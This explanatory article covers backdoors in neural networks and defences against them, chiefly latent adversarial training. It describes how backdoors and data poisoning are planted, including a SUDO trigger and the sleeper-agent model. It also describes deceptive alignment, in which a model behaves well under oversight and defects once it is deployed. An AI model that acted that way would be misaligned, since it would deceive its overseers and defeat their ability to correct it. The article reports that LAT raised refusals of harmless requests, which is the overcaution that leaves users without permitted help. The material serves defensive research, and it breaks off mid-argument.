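# Latent adversarial training and feature synthesis: two ways to deal with hidden behaviours in neural networks

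## Hidden behaviours and three ways to deal with them

A backdoor, which many researchers call a trojan, is a behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. What the network does when the trigger is present is called the response. On all other inputs the network works as its users expect. Feature synthesis and latent adversarial training (LAT) are two ways to deal with backdoors and with other behaviours that stay hidden in the same way. Feature synthesis tries to reconstruct the trigger so that a person can look at it. LAT changes the network so that the response stops appearing, without anyone having to find the trigger first.

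A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights. A training algorithm runs examples through the network, compares each output with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. Anyone who controls some of the examples therefore has some control over how the trained network behaves.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, used this to plant a backdoor in a network that sorts American road signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto stop signs in the training photographs and relabelled those signs as speed limits. When stop signs had the square, the trained network misclassified 90.3 per cent of them as speed limits. Its average accuracy on unaltered signs was 89.3 per cent, compared with 90.0 per cent for a network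 without the backdoor. The team also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it. The network labelled that sign a speed limit with 95 per cent confidence. The yellow square is the trigger, and the wrong label is the response.

Language models, which write text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, can carry backdoors too. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on ordinary text with a few spoiled documents mixed in. Each spoiled document contained up to 1,000 characters of normal text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. According to Anthropic's account of the work, the trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. The trained models continued normal text as usual but produced gibberish when the prompt ended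 with the trigger. In models from 600 million to 13 billion weights, 250 spoiled documents were enough to create the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The team chose gibberish, a mild response, because it is easy to measure, and Anthropic leaves open whether so few documents would be enough to produce more harmful responses.

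### Why testing and further training can miss a backdoor

Developers usually judge a network on a test set, which consists of examples kept out of training. A test set without triggers cannot reveal a response that needs one. Gu and colleagues designed their attack to exploit this. They assumed that a customer would measure a purchased network's accuracy on a private test set and accept the network if the accuracy was high enough, so the attacker's first aim was not to lower it. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, they planted 90 backdoors, one for each way of mistaking one digit for another. The error rate on clean images never rose more than 0.17 percentage points above that of the ordinary network.

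A tester would struggle to guess the trigger, because it can be almost anything. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) try to repair backdoored language models that respond to strings such as "CalatheaOrnata" and "ILoveAppleJuice", which no test set would include by chance. A close guess may not help either. Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that switches a model from English to German, and tested it with strings that resembled the trigger but didn't match it. The model nearly always stayed in English, so a tester who came close would usually have seen an ordinary answer.

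More training on clean data may not remove a backdoor, because training corrects errors and the backdoor causes none on clean data. It fades only if changes made for other reasons happen to disturb it. Gu and colleagues retrained their American road-sign network to recognise Swedish signs, using only clean images. The new network scored 74.9 per cent on clean Swedish signs and 61.6 per cent on signs with the trigger, a gap of 13.3 points. The gap was 2.5 points for a network with no backdoor in its history. However, the retraining replaced only the last layers, which is common practice but gives a backdoor a better chance of surviving than retraining the whole network would.

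The evidence from language models is mixed. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the German-switching backdoor slowly weakened. How quickly it weakened varied with how they had mixed the spoiled documents into the data, but they compared only three mixtures and declined to draw a general rule. They judge that earlier findings leave open whether a backdoor from early training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into a polite assistant. The safest conclusion is that clean training sometimes removes a backdoor, but a developer who does not know the trigger cannot tell whether it has.

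### Activations and adversarial training

Between input and output a network computes several layers of intermediate numbers, its activations, which researchers also call latents. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers in the layer before, adds a constant to each and passes the results through a simple non-linear function:

a(i) = φ( w(i) · a(i−1) + b(i) )

Here a(i) stands for the activations of layer i, w(i) and b(i) for its weights and constants, and φ for the non-linear function. The input, such as the brightness of every pixel, is a(0). After training, the weights stay fixed but the activations change with the input.

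A backdoor can show up in a network's activations. In the road-sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons (single positions in a layer) that became active only when the trigger was in the picture, and these neurons still responded to it after the network was retrained on Swedish signs. Finding them required comparing pictures with and without the trigger, which a developer who has never seen the trigger cannot do. Still, the finding suggests that a network's activations may contain clues that its ordinary outputs lack.

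Adversarial training is an older technique for making networks reliable, and it works on the input. For each training example an algorithm, the adversary, looks for a small alteration that makes the network's error as large as possible. The training step then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the right answer in spite of the alteration. In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that

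minimise Σ max L( f(x + δ; θ), y ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where x is an example, y its right answer, f the network and L the measure of error. The sum runs over the examples, and the adversary picks a separate alteration δ for each. The bound ε caps the size of δ, because an adversary with no limit could simply replace the picture with a different one. With text there is no such thing as a slightly altered word, so developers collect prompts that make the model fail, from human testers or from automated search, or they alter the numerical vectors that represent the words.

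Adversarial training repairs the failures that the adversary finds. If ε allows only a faint change to each pixel, the adversary cannot add a bright yellow square. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) note in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that in practice the technique struggles with failures that differ from the attacks used in training. A backdoor with an unknown trigger is very likely to be such a failure.

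### What each approach gives the developer

In feature synthesis, the developer picks an output, such as "speed limit", and an algorithm builds a picture or phrase from scratch that drives the network towards that output as strongly as possible. If the network has a backdoor, something like a yellow square may appear in the result, and a person may recognise it as out of place. Unlike feature attribution tools, which highlight the parts of a given input on which a decision depended, feature synthesis needs no example of the trigger. Casper points out in his 2024 MIT thesis, *Practical Diagnostic Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, that attribution tools can explain only specific examples, so they cannot help to diagnose a bug unless the developer already has data that sets it off.

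Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network by working out which computations its parts perform. In the most ambitious version, they try to rewrite the network as a readable program. For the road-sign network, an explanation might name the neurons that respond to yellow squares and trace how they raise the score for "speed limit". Researchers propose a hypothesis about the mechanism and then check it against the network. Stephen Casper, in a 2023 post on where interpretability research should go next, considers hypotheses easy to check but hard to propose.

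LAT works like adversarial training, except that the adversary alters the activations in a hidden layer instead of the input. The developer gets the same network with new weights, but does not learn what the trigger was or whether there was a backdoor at all.

### Detecting, identifying and removing

Discussions of backdoors often conflate detecting, identifying and removing them. Detecting a backdoor means establishing that the network has one. Identifying it means finding its trigger. Removing it means changing the network so that the trigger no longer causes the hidden behaviour. Casper drew part of this distinction in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, where he called the discovery of trojans an interpretability problem and their removal a robustness problem.

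A developer can manage one of these tasks and fail at the others. A company whose chatbot occasionally prints gibberish has detected a fault, but may not know which phrase causes it. Identifying the yellow square as the trigger doesn't change the network, but it makes removal much easier, because the developer can put yellow squares on stop signs, label them correctly and train on them. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't do this, which Sheshadri and colleagues give as the reason backdoors are hard to train away.

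Feature synthesis is a tool for identification. Mechanistic interpretability could in principle serve all three purposes, since a developer who understands a mechanism might also be able to remove it. LAT addresses only removal, and its success is hard to verify. The direct way to check that a backdoor is gone is to present the trigger, but the case for LAT is strongest when nobody knows the trigger.

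### Why researchers plant backdoors on purpose

Researchers can get around this problem in the laboratory by planting a backdoor themselves. Because they know the trigger and the response, they can hide both from the method under test and check its results afterwards. To test feature synthesis, they can ask whether people can identify the trigger from the synthetic images. To test LAT, they can present the trigger after training and count how often the response still appears. Casper's thesis presents a benchmark based on this approach, and Sheshadri and colleagues describe backdoors as a "challenging yet concrete model debugging problem".

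Malicious backdoors are a security threat, as the 250 documents show, but researchers also plant backdoors to stand in for faults that nobody intended. A network may have learned a bad behaviour that appears only in circumstances too rare for the test set to include. A more worrying possibility is what researchers call deceptive alignment, in which a model whose aims differ from its developers' behaves well while they can still correct it, then acts differently once it concludes that it is in real use. Such a model would need some sign that training is over. Casper gives the example of the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A model that misbehaved only when given those factors would pass every test, because its developers could not write the input that triggers it. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately planted a behaviour of this kind in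 a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves harmfully when the prompt indicates that the year is 2024.

Planted backdoors resemble other hidden behaviours only in part. An attacker usually plants one by adding crude, repetitive examples to the training data, and a fault that arose on its own might be represented quite differently in the network. Most planted backdoors also take effect as soon as the trigger appears, whereas a deceptive model could change its behaviour gradually and in ways that are hard to recognise as misbehaviour. A method that fails on planted backdoors would probably fail on the subtler cases too, but success on planted ones is weaker evidence that it would work on the others.

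### The claim from 2023

In early 2023 Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, wrote a series of blog posts about interpretability from an engineer's point of view. In the closing summary he called latent adversarial training (LAT) a "neglected but potentially very useful alternative" to mechanistic interpretability, which many people working on AI safety regarded as the main hope against deceptive alignment. In the post before that, he contrasted LAT with both "ineffective adversarial training" and "difficult mechanistic interpretability", and suggested that it might prevent the bad behaviour automatically during training.

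This was a conjecture. Casper had not yet run the experiment he proposed, though he wrote that he planned to start soon. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that others had trained image networks against altered activations since at least 2018, mostly to protect them from small changes to the input. Casper thought researchers had neglected using the technique against failures that developers cannot trigger themselves.

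LAT is an "alternative" to the other approaches only for removing hidden behaviours. It cannot replace a method meant to show a person the trigger or the mechanism, since it shows neither, so for those purposes it would have to be used alongside the others. This reading fits Casper's advice in the same series, where he told interpretability researchers to aim for "a toolbox – not a silver bullet". He later co-wrote two of the 2024 papers that tested LAT on backdoors (Casper et al. and Sheshadri et al.), so a good part of the evidence for his claim comes from his own work.

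## How latent adversarial training works

Latent adversarial training (LAT) alters the activations of a hidden layer, so we describe the network as two parts, split at that layer. The lower part, f, turns an input x into activations f(x). The upper part, g, turns those activations into an output, so the whole network computes g(f(x)). From here on, f means only the lower part, not the whole network as in the earlier formula for adversarial training.

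### The objectives

In this notation, ordinary adversarial training looks for the weights θ that

minimise Σ max L( g( f(xᵢ + δᵢ) ), yᵢ ), subject to ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

As before, xᵢ is a training example, yᵢ its right answer, L the measure of error (the loss), δᵢ the adversary's alteration and ε the largest size it may have. The weights θ now cover both f and g. LAT moves δᵢ out of the inner bracket:

minimise Σ max L( g( f(xᵢ) + δᵢ ), yᵢ ), subject to ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

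The alteration now has one component for every activation in the layer instead of one for every pixel. This is untargeted LAT as Casper and colleagues use it. The adversary pushes the network away from the right answer without aiming for a particular wrong one.

Targeted LAT aims for a particular bad output ỹᵢ, which the developer supplies. The adversary looks for the δᵢ that

minimises L( g( f(xᵢ) + δᵢ ), ỹᵢ ), subject to ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

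The training algorithm then changes θ to reduce L( g( f(xᵢ) + δᵢ ), yᵢ ) while that δᵢ is in place.

Sheshadri and colleagues apply this to chat models with training examples that have three parts: a prompt, a harmless completion c (usually a refusal) and a harmful completion r. If P(c) and P(r) are the probabilities that the perturbed model gives to the two completions, the losses are

adversary: −log P(r) − log( 1 − P(c) )

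model: −log P(c) − log( 1 − P(r) )

The two losses are the same except that c and r have changed places. For backdoors, the team replaces them with the loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a model on pairs of better and worse answers:

−log σ( β log( P(c) / P*(c) ) − β log( P(r) / P*(r) ) )

P* is the probability that an unperturbed, frozen copy of the original model assigns to the completion. The loss falls when the harmless completion gains more probability, relative to the frozen copy, than the harmful one does. The constant β sets how strongly this comparison counts, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The adversary again uses the same loss with c and r swapped.

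Untargeted LAT needs only correct answers, while targeted LAT also needs some idea of the bad behaviour, though not of its trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two on Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta, using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT or slightly worse against most attacks. It did much worse when the attacker wrote the opening words of the model's answer, and when an automated search (greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG) found a string of tokens to append to the request. But it did less damage to the model's general abilities than targeted LAT.

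### One training step

Training alternates between a search for δ and an update of θ. For each batch of examples, the training program does the following:

1. It runs the examples through f and stores the activations.
2. It adds a small starting perturbation δ to the activations, runs g and computes the adversary's loss. Working backwards through g, it then computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to δ would alter the loss fastest. The weights stay fixed during this search.
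3. It moves δ a short way in the direction that helps the adversary. If δ is now longer than ε, the program shrinks it to length ε and keeps its direction: δ ← δ × ε / ‖δ‖. This cut is the projection in projected gradient descent (PGD). The program repeats steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
4. It holds the final δ fixed, computes the model's loss against the right answers and finds the gradient of that loss for the weights.
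5. It adds the gradient from a batch of ordinary, unperturbed examples, updates the weights and throws δ away.

The search for δ takes about two-thirds of the computation when it uses eight PGD steps, according to an estimate by He, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*.

The ordinary examples in step 5 are an addition to the basic objective. Sheshadri and colleagues found that they stabilise training and reduce side effects. One version trains the model to reproduce good answers to harmless prompts. Another adds a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token have drifted from those of the frozen original:

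KL = Σ P*(y) log( P*(y) / P(y) )

The sum runs over the possible next tokens y, and the penalty is zero when the two models agree exactly. The team used example answers for Llama 2 and the penalty for Llama 3, and found that the penalty generally worked better. They hypothesise that a capable model may lose ability by imitating answers worse than its own, whereas the penalty only trains it to stay as it was. They did not test this separately.

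After training, the developer uses the network without the adversary, so it runs as fast as before. Casper and colleagues use the perturbations to represent unforeseen differences between development and real use. They do not expect a real attacker to alter the activations directly.

### A worked example

A very small network shows how this can remove a fault that ordinary training never touches. Its input is 20 bits, each 0 or 1, and it has a single hidden unit:

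h = ReLU( b₁ + b₂ + … + b₂₀ − 19 )

ReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into zero. The unit therefore equals 1 when all 20 bits are on, and 0 otherwise. The output is w·h, with w = 10, and the correct output is always 0. Only one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs reveals the fault. A test set of 10,000 random inputs would have about a 1 per cent chance of including it.

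With squared loss, (w·h)², the gradient for w is 2·w·h². On every input except the trigger, h is 0, so the gradient is also 0. Training on the other 1,048,575 inputs would leave w at 10, however long it continued. Ordinary adversarial training with PGD would do little better. A random input has about ten bits on, far too few to activate the ReLU, so the adversary's gradient is also zero and PGD has no direction in which to change the bits.

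Now let f compute h and let g multiply it by w, and allow the adversary to change h by up to ε = 0.5. On an ordinary input, h + δ is just δ, and the loss is (w·δ)². The adversary does best with δ = 0.5 (or −0.5), where the output is 5 and the loss 25. The gradient for w is now 2·w·0.5² = 0.5·w. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update gives

w ← w − 0.1 × 0.5·w = 0.95·w

The weight falls from 10 to 9.5, then to 9.03. After 50 steps it is 10 × 0.95⁵⁰, so the full trigger now yields about 0.77 instead of 10. No training input had all its bits on, and the developer still does not know that this was the trigger.

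The result in this example depends on the attack's size, location and starting point. With a bound of ε, each step multiplies w by 1 − 0.2·ε². With ε = 0.1, w would still be about 9.05 after 50 steps. With ε above about 3.2, each update would overshoot zero so far that w would grow in magnitude. If the adversary altered the sum before the ReLU, a change of 0.5 would have an effect only on the 21 inputs with at least 19 bits on. PGD also has to start from a small random value, because at δ = 0 the adversary's gradient is zero and PGD would never move.

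The example is too easy in that the hidden unit has no legitimate use, so shrinking w does no harm. If correct answers on other inputs also depended on that unit, the same updates would damage those answers, and training on the ordinary examples in step 5 would have to increase w again. The example also assumes that a bounded perturbation can trigger the fault, which is a separate theoretical question.

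### Choosing the layer, the positions and the bound

Nobody has a formula for the best layer to attack. Casper and colleagues tried several and kept those that gave good results on both clean and attacked inputs. In DeBERTa-v3-large, a text classifier with 24 layers, most early layers worked fairly well, and layer 3 worked best on average over three training runs. To compare layers fairly, they set ε in proportion to the size of each layer's activations. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results by attacking several layers at once, each with its own bound, and settled on four layers spread evenly through the network. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) went back to a single layer, about a third of the way up.

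| Work | Network | Layers attacked | Limit on the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | ResNet-50, image classifier | after the last residual block | one bound, several values tried |
| Casper and colleagues | DeBERTa-v3-large, text classifier | 3 of 24 | one bound, several values tried |
| Casper and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat | 4 of 32 | one bound, several values tried |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat, jailbreaks | 8, 16, 24 and 30 | separate bound for each layer |
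| Sheshadri and colleagues | five backdoored language models | 4, 12, 20 and 28 | separate bound for each layer |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B | 10 | fixed length of 1.5 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 10 | fixed length of 15 |

The last two rows differ tenfold, so a value that works well for one model is little guide to what will work for another. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that perturbation size is hard to interpret and that they know of no principled way to choose it. They also found LAT less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and more work to configure. This is a particular problem for hidden behaviours, because a developer who does not know the trigger cannot check which settings remove the backdoor and must choose them by some other test.

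In language models, both teams from 2024 perturb the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Casper and colleagues also tried perturbing the queries, keys and values, the vectors that attention uses to move information between tokens, but perturbing the residual stream consistently worked best. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the token positions in the prompt, because in targeted LAT the adversary uses the harmful completion while the model trains on the harmless one. A perturbation fitted to the words of one completion would make no sense applied to the words of the other.

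For language models, researchers usually measure the size of δ by its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared components. Limiting this norm still lets the adversary push a few activations to values they never normally take. Casper and colleagues therefore clip each perturbed activation to the range between the smallest and largest unperturbed values among all neurons in the batch. This clipping would make the method fail in the 20-bit network. In a batch without the trigger, h is always 0, so the permitted range would run from 0 to 0 and the perturbation would vanish. A real layer has many neurons, so the shared range still allows the adversary to perturb a neuron that is 0 throughout the batch, whereas clipping each neuron to its own range would keep that neuron at 0.

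A similar problem arises when the bound depends on how much each neuron varies. Casper and colleagues tried scaling the perturbation by the standard deviation of each neuron's activations in the batch, so that the adversary could make larger changes to neurons that vary more. A neuron that responds only to a trigger hardly varies on clean data, so scaling alone would leave the adversary almost unable to perturb it. Their formula includes a minimum that still allows a small perturbation. In their experiments, the results with and without scaling did not clearly differ.

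### Origins and computing cost

LAT began as a way to make image classifiers more robust that took little compute. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training* (2018). Several teams followed with smaller experiments, including Park and Lee in *Reliably Fast Adversarial Training via Latent Adversarial Perturbation* (2021). Casper and colleagues, who review this work, note that several of these teams found that LAT improved both resistance to small changes in the input and accuracy on clean images. The gain in clean accuracy made LAT attractive because ordinary adversarial training typically lowers it, but none of these teams used LAT on backdoors.

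Part of the saving comes from computing the activations f(x) only once. They do not depend on δ, so each PGD step repeats only the passes through g. Attacking a later layer saves more because g is smaller. Attacking the early layers that work well in language models saves little, since an attack on layer 4 of 32 still has to run the other 28 layers at every step.

Language models also benefit more because tokens cannot change by small amounts, so an adversary that works on text has to test many possible substitutions. Perturbing the embeddings, the vectors into which a model converts its tokens before the first layer, takes much less computation. Xhonneux and colleagues did this with targeted attacks in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024). Embedding-space training amounts to LAT with the cut at the very bottom of the network, where f only looks up a vector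 for each token. Casper and colleagues use embedding-space training as the "adversarial training" they compare with LAT on text, so they are comparing a low cut with a slightly higher one.

Sheshadri and colleagues measured the saving in computation against R2D2, a defence that uses GCG to search for harmful strings of tokens and trains the model on them. They counted forward and backward passes during the training of Llama 2, with plain refusal training as one unit. R2D2 took 6,558 units. Refusal training with both embedding-space and latent adversaries needed only 9, more than 700 times fewer, and did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure. In GPU hours the saving was only about 36-fold. GPU hours are the better guide to what a developer would pay, because a computer can run many of R2D2's passes at the same time, which the count of passes doesn't reflect.

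Embedding-space training without the latent adversary also took 9 units of computation, so the reduction is not specific to hidden layers. It also beat R2D2 against several of the attacks. Both methods need less computation because they search over continuous numbers rather than tokens. He and colleagues found a smaller advantage in 2026, when they trained text classifiers with a version of R2D2 that reuses old attacks. One step of R2D2 took about 22 times as much computation as one step of LAT on Llama 3.1 8B, but only five or six times as much on two smaller models. LAT clearly takes less computation than searching through tokens, but the factor of 700 comes from one experiment.

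LAT's low compute requirements have encouraged uses unrelated to backdoors. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, adapt LAT to stop a model from repeating private documents word for word, and add a separate monitor to catch paraphrases.

### Low-rank LAT with a smaller attack model

He and colleagues try to make LAT cheaper still, both when it updates the weights and when it searches for δ. For the updates, they freeze the whole network and train only a small correction to the activations at one layer:

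h ← h + Rᵀ( W·h + b − R·h )

Here h is the vector of activations at one token position. The matrix R defines a few directions, and R·h gives the vector's coordinates along them. The correction replaces those coordinates with W·h + b and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. "Low-rank" refers to the small number of directions. On Llama 3.1 8B, the correction has about half a million trainable parameters, equal to 0.0066 per cent of the number of weights in the model.

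The correction has to cover enough token positions. The classifiers in this study read their verdict from the last token, so it might seem sufficient to repair only that one. However, attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, mixes earlier positions into the last. He and colleagues prove a lower bound on the damage that remains:

‖ô − o‖ ≥ ‖ Σ αₜ·V·Δₜ ‖ − E

Here o is the attention output at the last token on a clean input, and ô is the same output under attack when the correction has repaired only the last token. The sum runs over the earlier tokens under attack. Δₜ is the unrepaired perturbation at token t, αₜ is the weight that the last token gives to it, and V is the matrix that converts activations into what attention passes on. E collects errors in the repair and changes in the attention weights. Unless E is large, perturbations at earlier tokens still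 affect the output at the last token. In an experiment on Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, GCG attacks succeeded 61 per cent of the time when the correction covered one token and 26 per cent when it covered the last 20. Corrections in very late layers worked poorly, because by then the perturbation had spread too far for a small repair.

To make the search for δ cheaper, the team runs PGD on a reduced copy of the model, the surrogate, and applies the resulting perturbation to the full model. They got the idea from research in mechanistic interpretability suggesting that a small part of a network, a circuit, often produces a given behaviour. They score each neuron in the model's feed-forward blocks, which hold about two-thirds of the weights, by

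score = Σ | a × ∂L/∂a |

where a is the neuron's activation, ∂L/∂a is the effect of a small change in it on the loss, and the sum runs over tokens in a sample of clean training data. They then drop the lowest-scoring quarter of the neurons. On Pythia this reduced the computation per step by about 20 per cent, while the success rate of GCG attacks on the trained model rose from 26 to 33 per cent. When they dropped half the neurons, it rose to 89 per cent. Choosing a quarter at random was just as bad, at 95 per cent.

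The main test used classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker appends tokens to a review to flip the label.

| Model | GCG success: no defence | R2D2 | LAT | Low-rank LAT | Trillion operations per step: LAT | Low-rank LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 58% | 2% | 15% | 167.0 | 139.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 99% | 35% | 10% | 26% | 66.4 | 39.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 19% | 14% | 33% | 28.6 | 19.6 |

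On average the variant needs 29.6 per cent less computation than full LAT, but on the largest model it saves only 16 per cent and lets through about seven times as many attacks. Qwen did worse still against random strings of tokens, which succeeded 38 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent under full LAT. The memory saving may be the better reason to use the variant, since peak GPU memory fell by 57 to 74 per cent.

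Building the surrogate could remove the neurons behind a hidden behaviour, because the score multiplies a neuron's effect by its activation on clean data. In the 20-bit network, h is 0 on clean data, so its score is 0 and it would be among the first neurons removed. The adversary would then search a copy of the network without the fault. A real trigger neuron may not be completely inactive on clean data, and the update still uses the full model, so some perturbations might reach it by chance. The question remains open because He and colleagues tested attacks on classifiers and no backdoors.

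### Target-free LAT

Chen and colleagues focus on the variety of the attacks. Targeted LAT pushes the model towards a fixed harmful answer, usually one that complies with the request. Real jailbreaks also draw out role-play, code and answers in other languages, and a model that has only learned to resist plain compliance may still produce these.

Their adversary therefore learns K directions v₁ to v_K at once, each a vector of length 1, with no example of a bad answer to aim for. It adds a direction, multiplied by a strength λ, to the activations at every token position in layer 10. It then measures how much the activations have moved in layer 20, where the authors expect to see the model's decision about how to respond. The average movement over a batch of harmful prompts is cₖ, and the K averages form the columns of a matrix C. The adversary chooses the directions that

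maximise ‖C‖∗, subject to ‖vₖ‖ = 1

where ‖C‖∗ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. This number grows when the movements are large and when they point in different directions. Two movements of length 1 give a nuclear norm of 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles. Averaging over prompts has a further effect: a direction scores well only if it moves the activations the same way for most of the prompts.

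Untargeted LAT also needs no bad answer, but its adversary still works by raising the loss on the right one. The target-free adversary does not use the output at all. Training uses the right answers only in the second half of the step, when the model learns to refuse the harmful prompts under all the directions while a KL penalty keeps its answers to ordinary prompts close to its original ones. Unlike Sheshadri and colleagues, Chen and colleagues leave the perturbation in place for the ordinary prompts too.

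In the main experiments, K is 64 and the adversary takes ten optimisation steps on batches of eight prompts. In one recorded run, random starting directions produced harmful answers 17 per cent of the time, and the optimised ones did so 67 per cent of the time. Each pass serves all 64 directions, so the search needs about 0.3 passes per direction, compared with 20 for a single targeted perturbation. However, it needs roughly 64 times as much memory for activations.

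The team tested three models, each with seven or eight billion weights, against seven kinds of jailbreak and graded the answers from 0 (harmless) to 100. In 20 of the 21 comparisons, target-free LAT scored lower than targeted LAT. For GCG attacks on Qwen2.5 7B, the score was 49.9 before any defence, 6.9 after targeted LAT and 1.3 after target-free LAT. The gap was widest for requests hidden in computer code, where targeted LAT lowered Qwen's score only from 23.3 to 19.9 and target-free LAT lowered it to 6.3. Llama 3 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

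Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to the variety of the directions. In a follow-up on Qwen, they compared training with 512 directions, the 64 most dissimilar of those, one targeted direction, and no adversary. The 64 directions worked as well as the 512, and both worked much better than the other two setups, so the number of directions alone is unlikely to explain the gain. But they did not test 64 similar directions, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of variety from the effect of using more than one direction.

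All versions of LAT in this study made the models refuse more harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. On Llama 3, refusals of such requests rose from 10 per cent to 38 per cent after targeted LAT and to 20 per cent after target-free LAT. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) compared LAT with their own defence, which adjusts selected internal features while the model runs. LAT achieved higher peak safety on three of four models, but its balance between safety and usefulness was fixed once training ended, whereas developers could adjust the other defence's balance at any time. On the fourth model, Llama 3.1 8B, the two defences were about equally safe, but LAT left the model markedly less useful.

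A target-free adversary needs no sample of a backdoor's response, so it would suit a backdoor whose response nobody knows. Chen and colleagues did not try this. They gave the adversary harmful prompts, where the right answer was known to be refusal, and trained the model to refuse, whereas a backdoor might activate on any prompt. They also note that adding a vector explores straight lines around the activations that ordinary inputs produce, and the states that real attacks produce may not lie along those lines. This limit applies to every form of LAT described here.

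## The theoretical case for attacking activations

The argument for using LAT against hidden behaviours developed in blog posts between 2019 and 2023, mostly apart from the work on image classifiers. The posts raised concerns about deceptive models and about triggers that no developer could produce for ordinary adversarial training.

### Describing an input instead of producing it

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) starts from the limits of testing. Suppose that a model has behaved well for n steps of training and will then run for m steps in real use, and that every step carries the same unknown chance of a serious failure. If all values of that chance seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of at least one failure in use is

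m / (m + n + 1)

After a million good steps, the chance of a failure somewhere in the next million is still about one half.

Even this estimate assumes that training and real use look the same to the model. A deceptive model might tell them apart by the date alone, since no training text comes from the future. Hubinger also uses Paul Christiano's RSA-2048 example. A computer can check almost instantly whether two numbers multiply to RSA-2048, so a model could easily recognise a trigger that no adversary can produce.

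Christiano proposed relaxing the adversary's task by letting it describe an input instead of producing one. Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. An example is "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer judges whether the model would behave unacceptably on an input of that kind, and if so, training penalises the model. Christiano wanted the adversary to find a bad pseudo-input easily whenever one exists, but he also wanted a good model to be able to pass on every pseudo-input. He therefore excluded descriptions such as "a distribution over inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone", because the failure is part of the description and no model could pass. Honest mistakes do not count as unacceptable, and Christiano hoped that a model could avoid unacceptable behaviour without becoming much worse at its work.

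Hubinger added weights, so that likely situations count for more:

P(failure) ≈ max over α of P(α) × P(failure | α)

Here α is a description, P(α) is the probability that an input in real use fits it, and P(failure | α) is the probability that the model fails on such an input. A description that no real input fits has P(α) = 0, so it contributes nothing.

In Hubinger's scheme, the adversary and the overseer are both "amplified" versions of the model, such as the model working with people, and they answer questions about the model in words. He concluded that progress depended on better tools for seeing inside models. His version of relaxed adversarial training therefore needed interpretability research, and Casper later presented LAT as an alternative to that research.

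One reader objected that the adversary still has the harder job, because it must propose situations that the model only has to recognise. The same reader suggested that an adversary that could see inside the model would have less to work out, because a model that plans to misbehave in some situation has usually thought of that situation already. However, this does not cover a model that becomes deceptive only after it has learned more or had longer to think, because such a model contains no plan for the adversary to find during training.

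### The switch inside the network

*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) replaces the verbal description with a change to the activations. Jermyn calls the model being trained the Agent and its adversary the Surgeon. The Surgeon receives the Agent's activations and planned output, then alters some of the activations to produce a high loss. Jermyn wanted the Surgeon to be a simple search procedure, because a large model in that role might have aims of its own.

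A model that changes its behaviour only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048 has to compute whether they are present, and its later layers have to use the result. If a single activation holds that result, the Surgeon can change it without factoring the number. The altered activations then serve as a pseudo-input, representing an input that would put the network in this state, whether or not anyone could write one.

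An unrestricted Surgeon could cause any failure. To make a language model print "kill", it would only have to push the last layer towards that word. Jermyn therefore suggested keeping the Surgeon out of the last few layers, letting it change only perhaps 10 per cent of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change. A developer could loosen these limits as the Agent improved. Jermyn expected developers to notice easily if the Surgeon was too strong, because the Agent would fail every time. A Surgeon that is too weak would not show up in the loss, which is low both when the network has no switch and when it has one that the Surgeon cannot reach.

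### The relaxation bound

A short inequality makes the argument exact. Let x be an ordinary training input and x′ the same input with the trigger added, and suppose that both have the same right answer y. In the notation for LAT, where f is the lower part of the network and g the upper part, the trigger changes the activations by

d = f(x′) − f(x)

If ‖d‖ ≤ ε, the adversary is free to choose δ = d. The worst perturbation it could choose does at least as much damage as d, so

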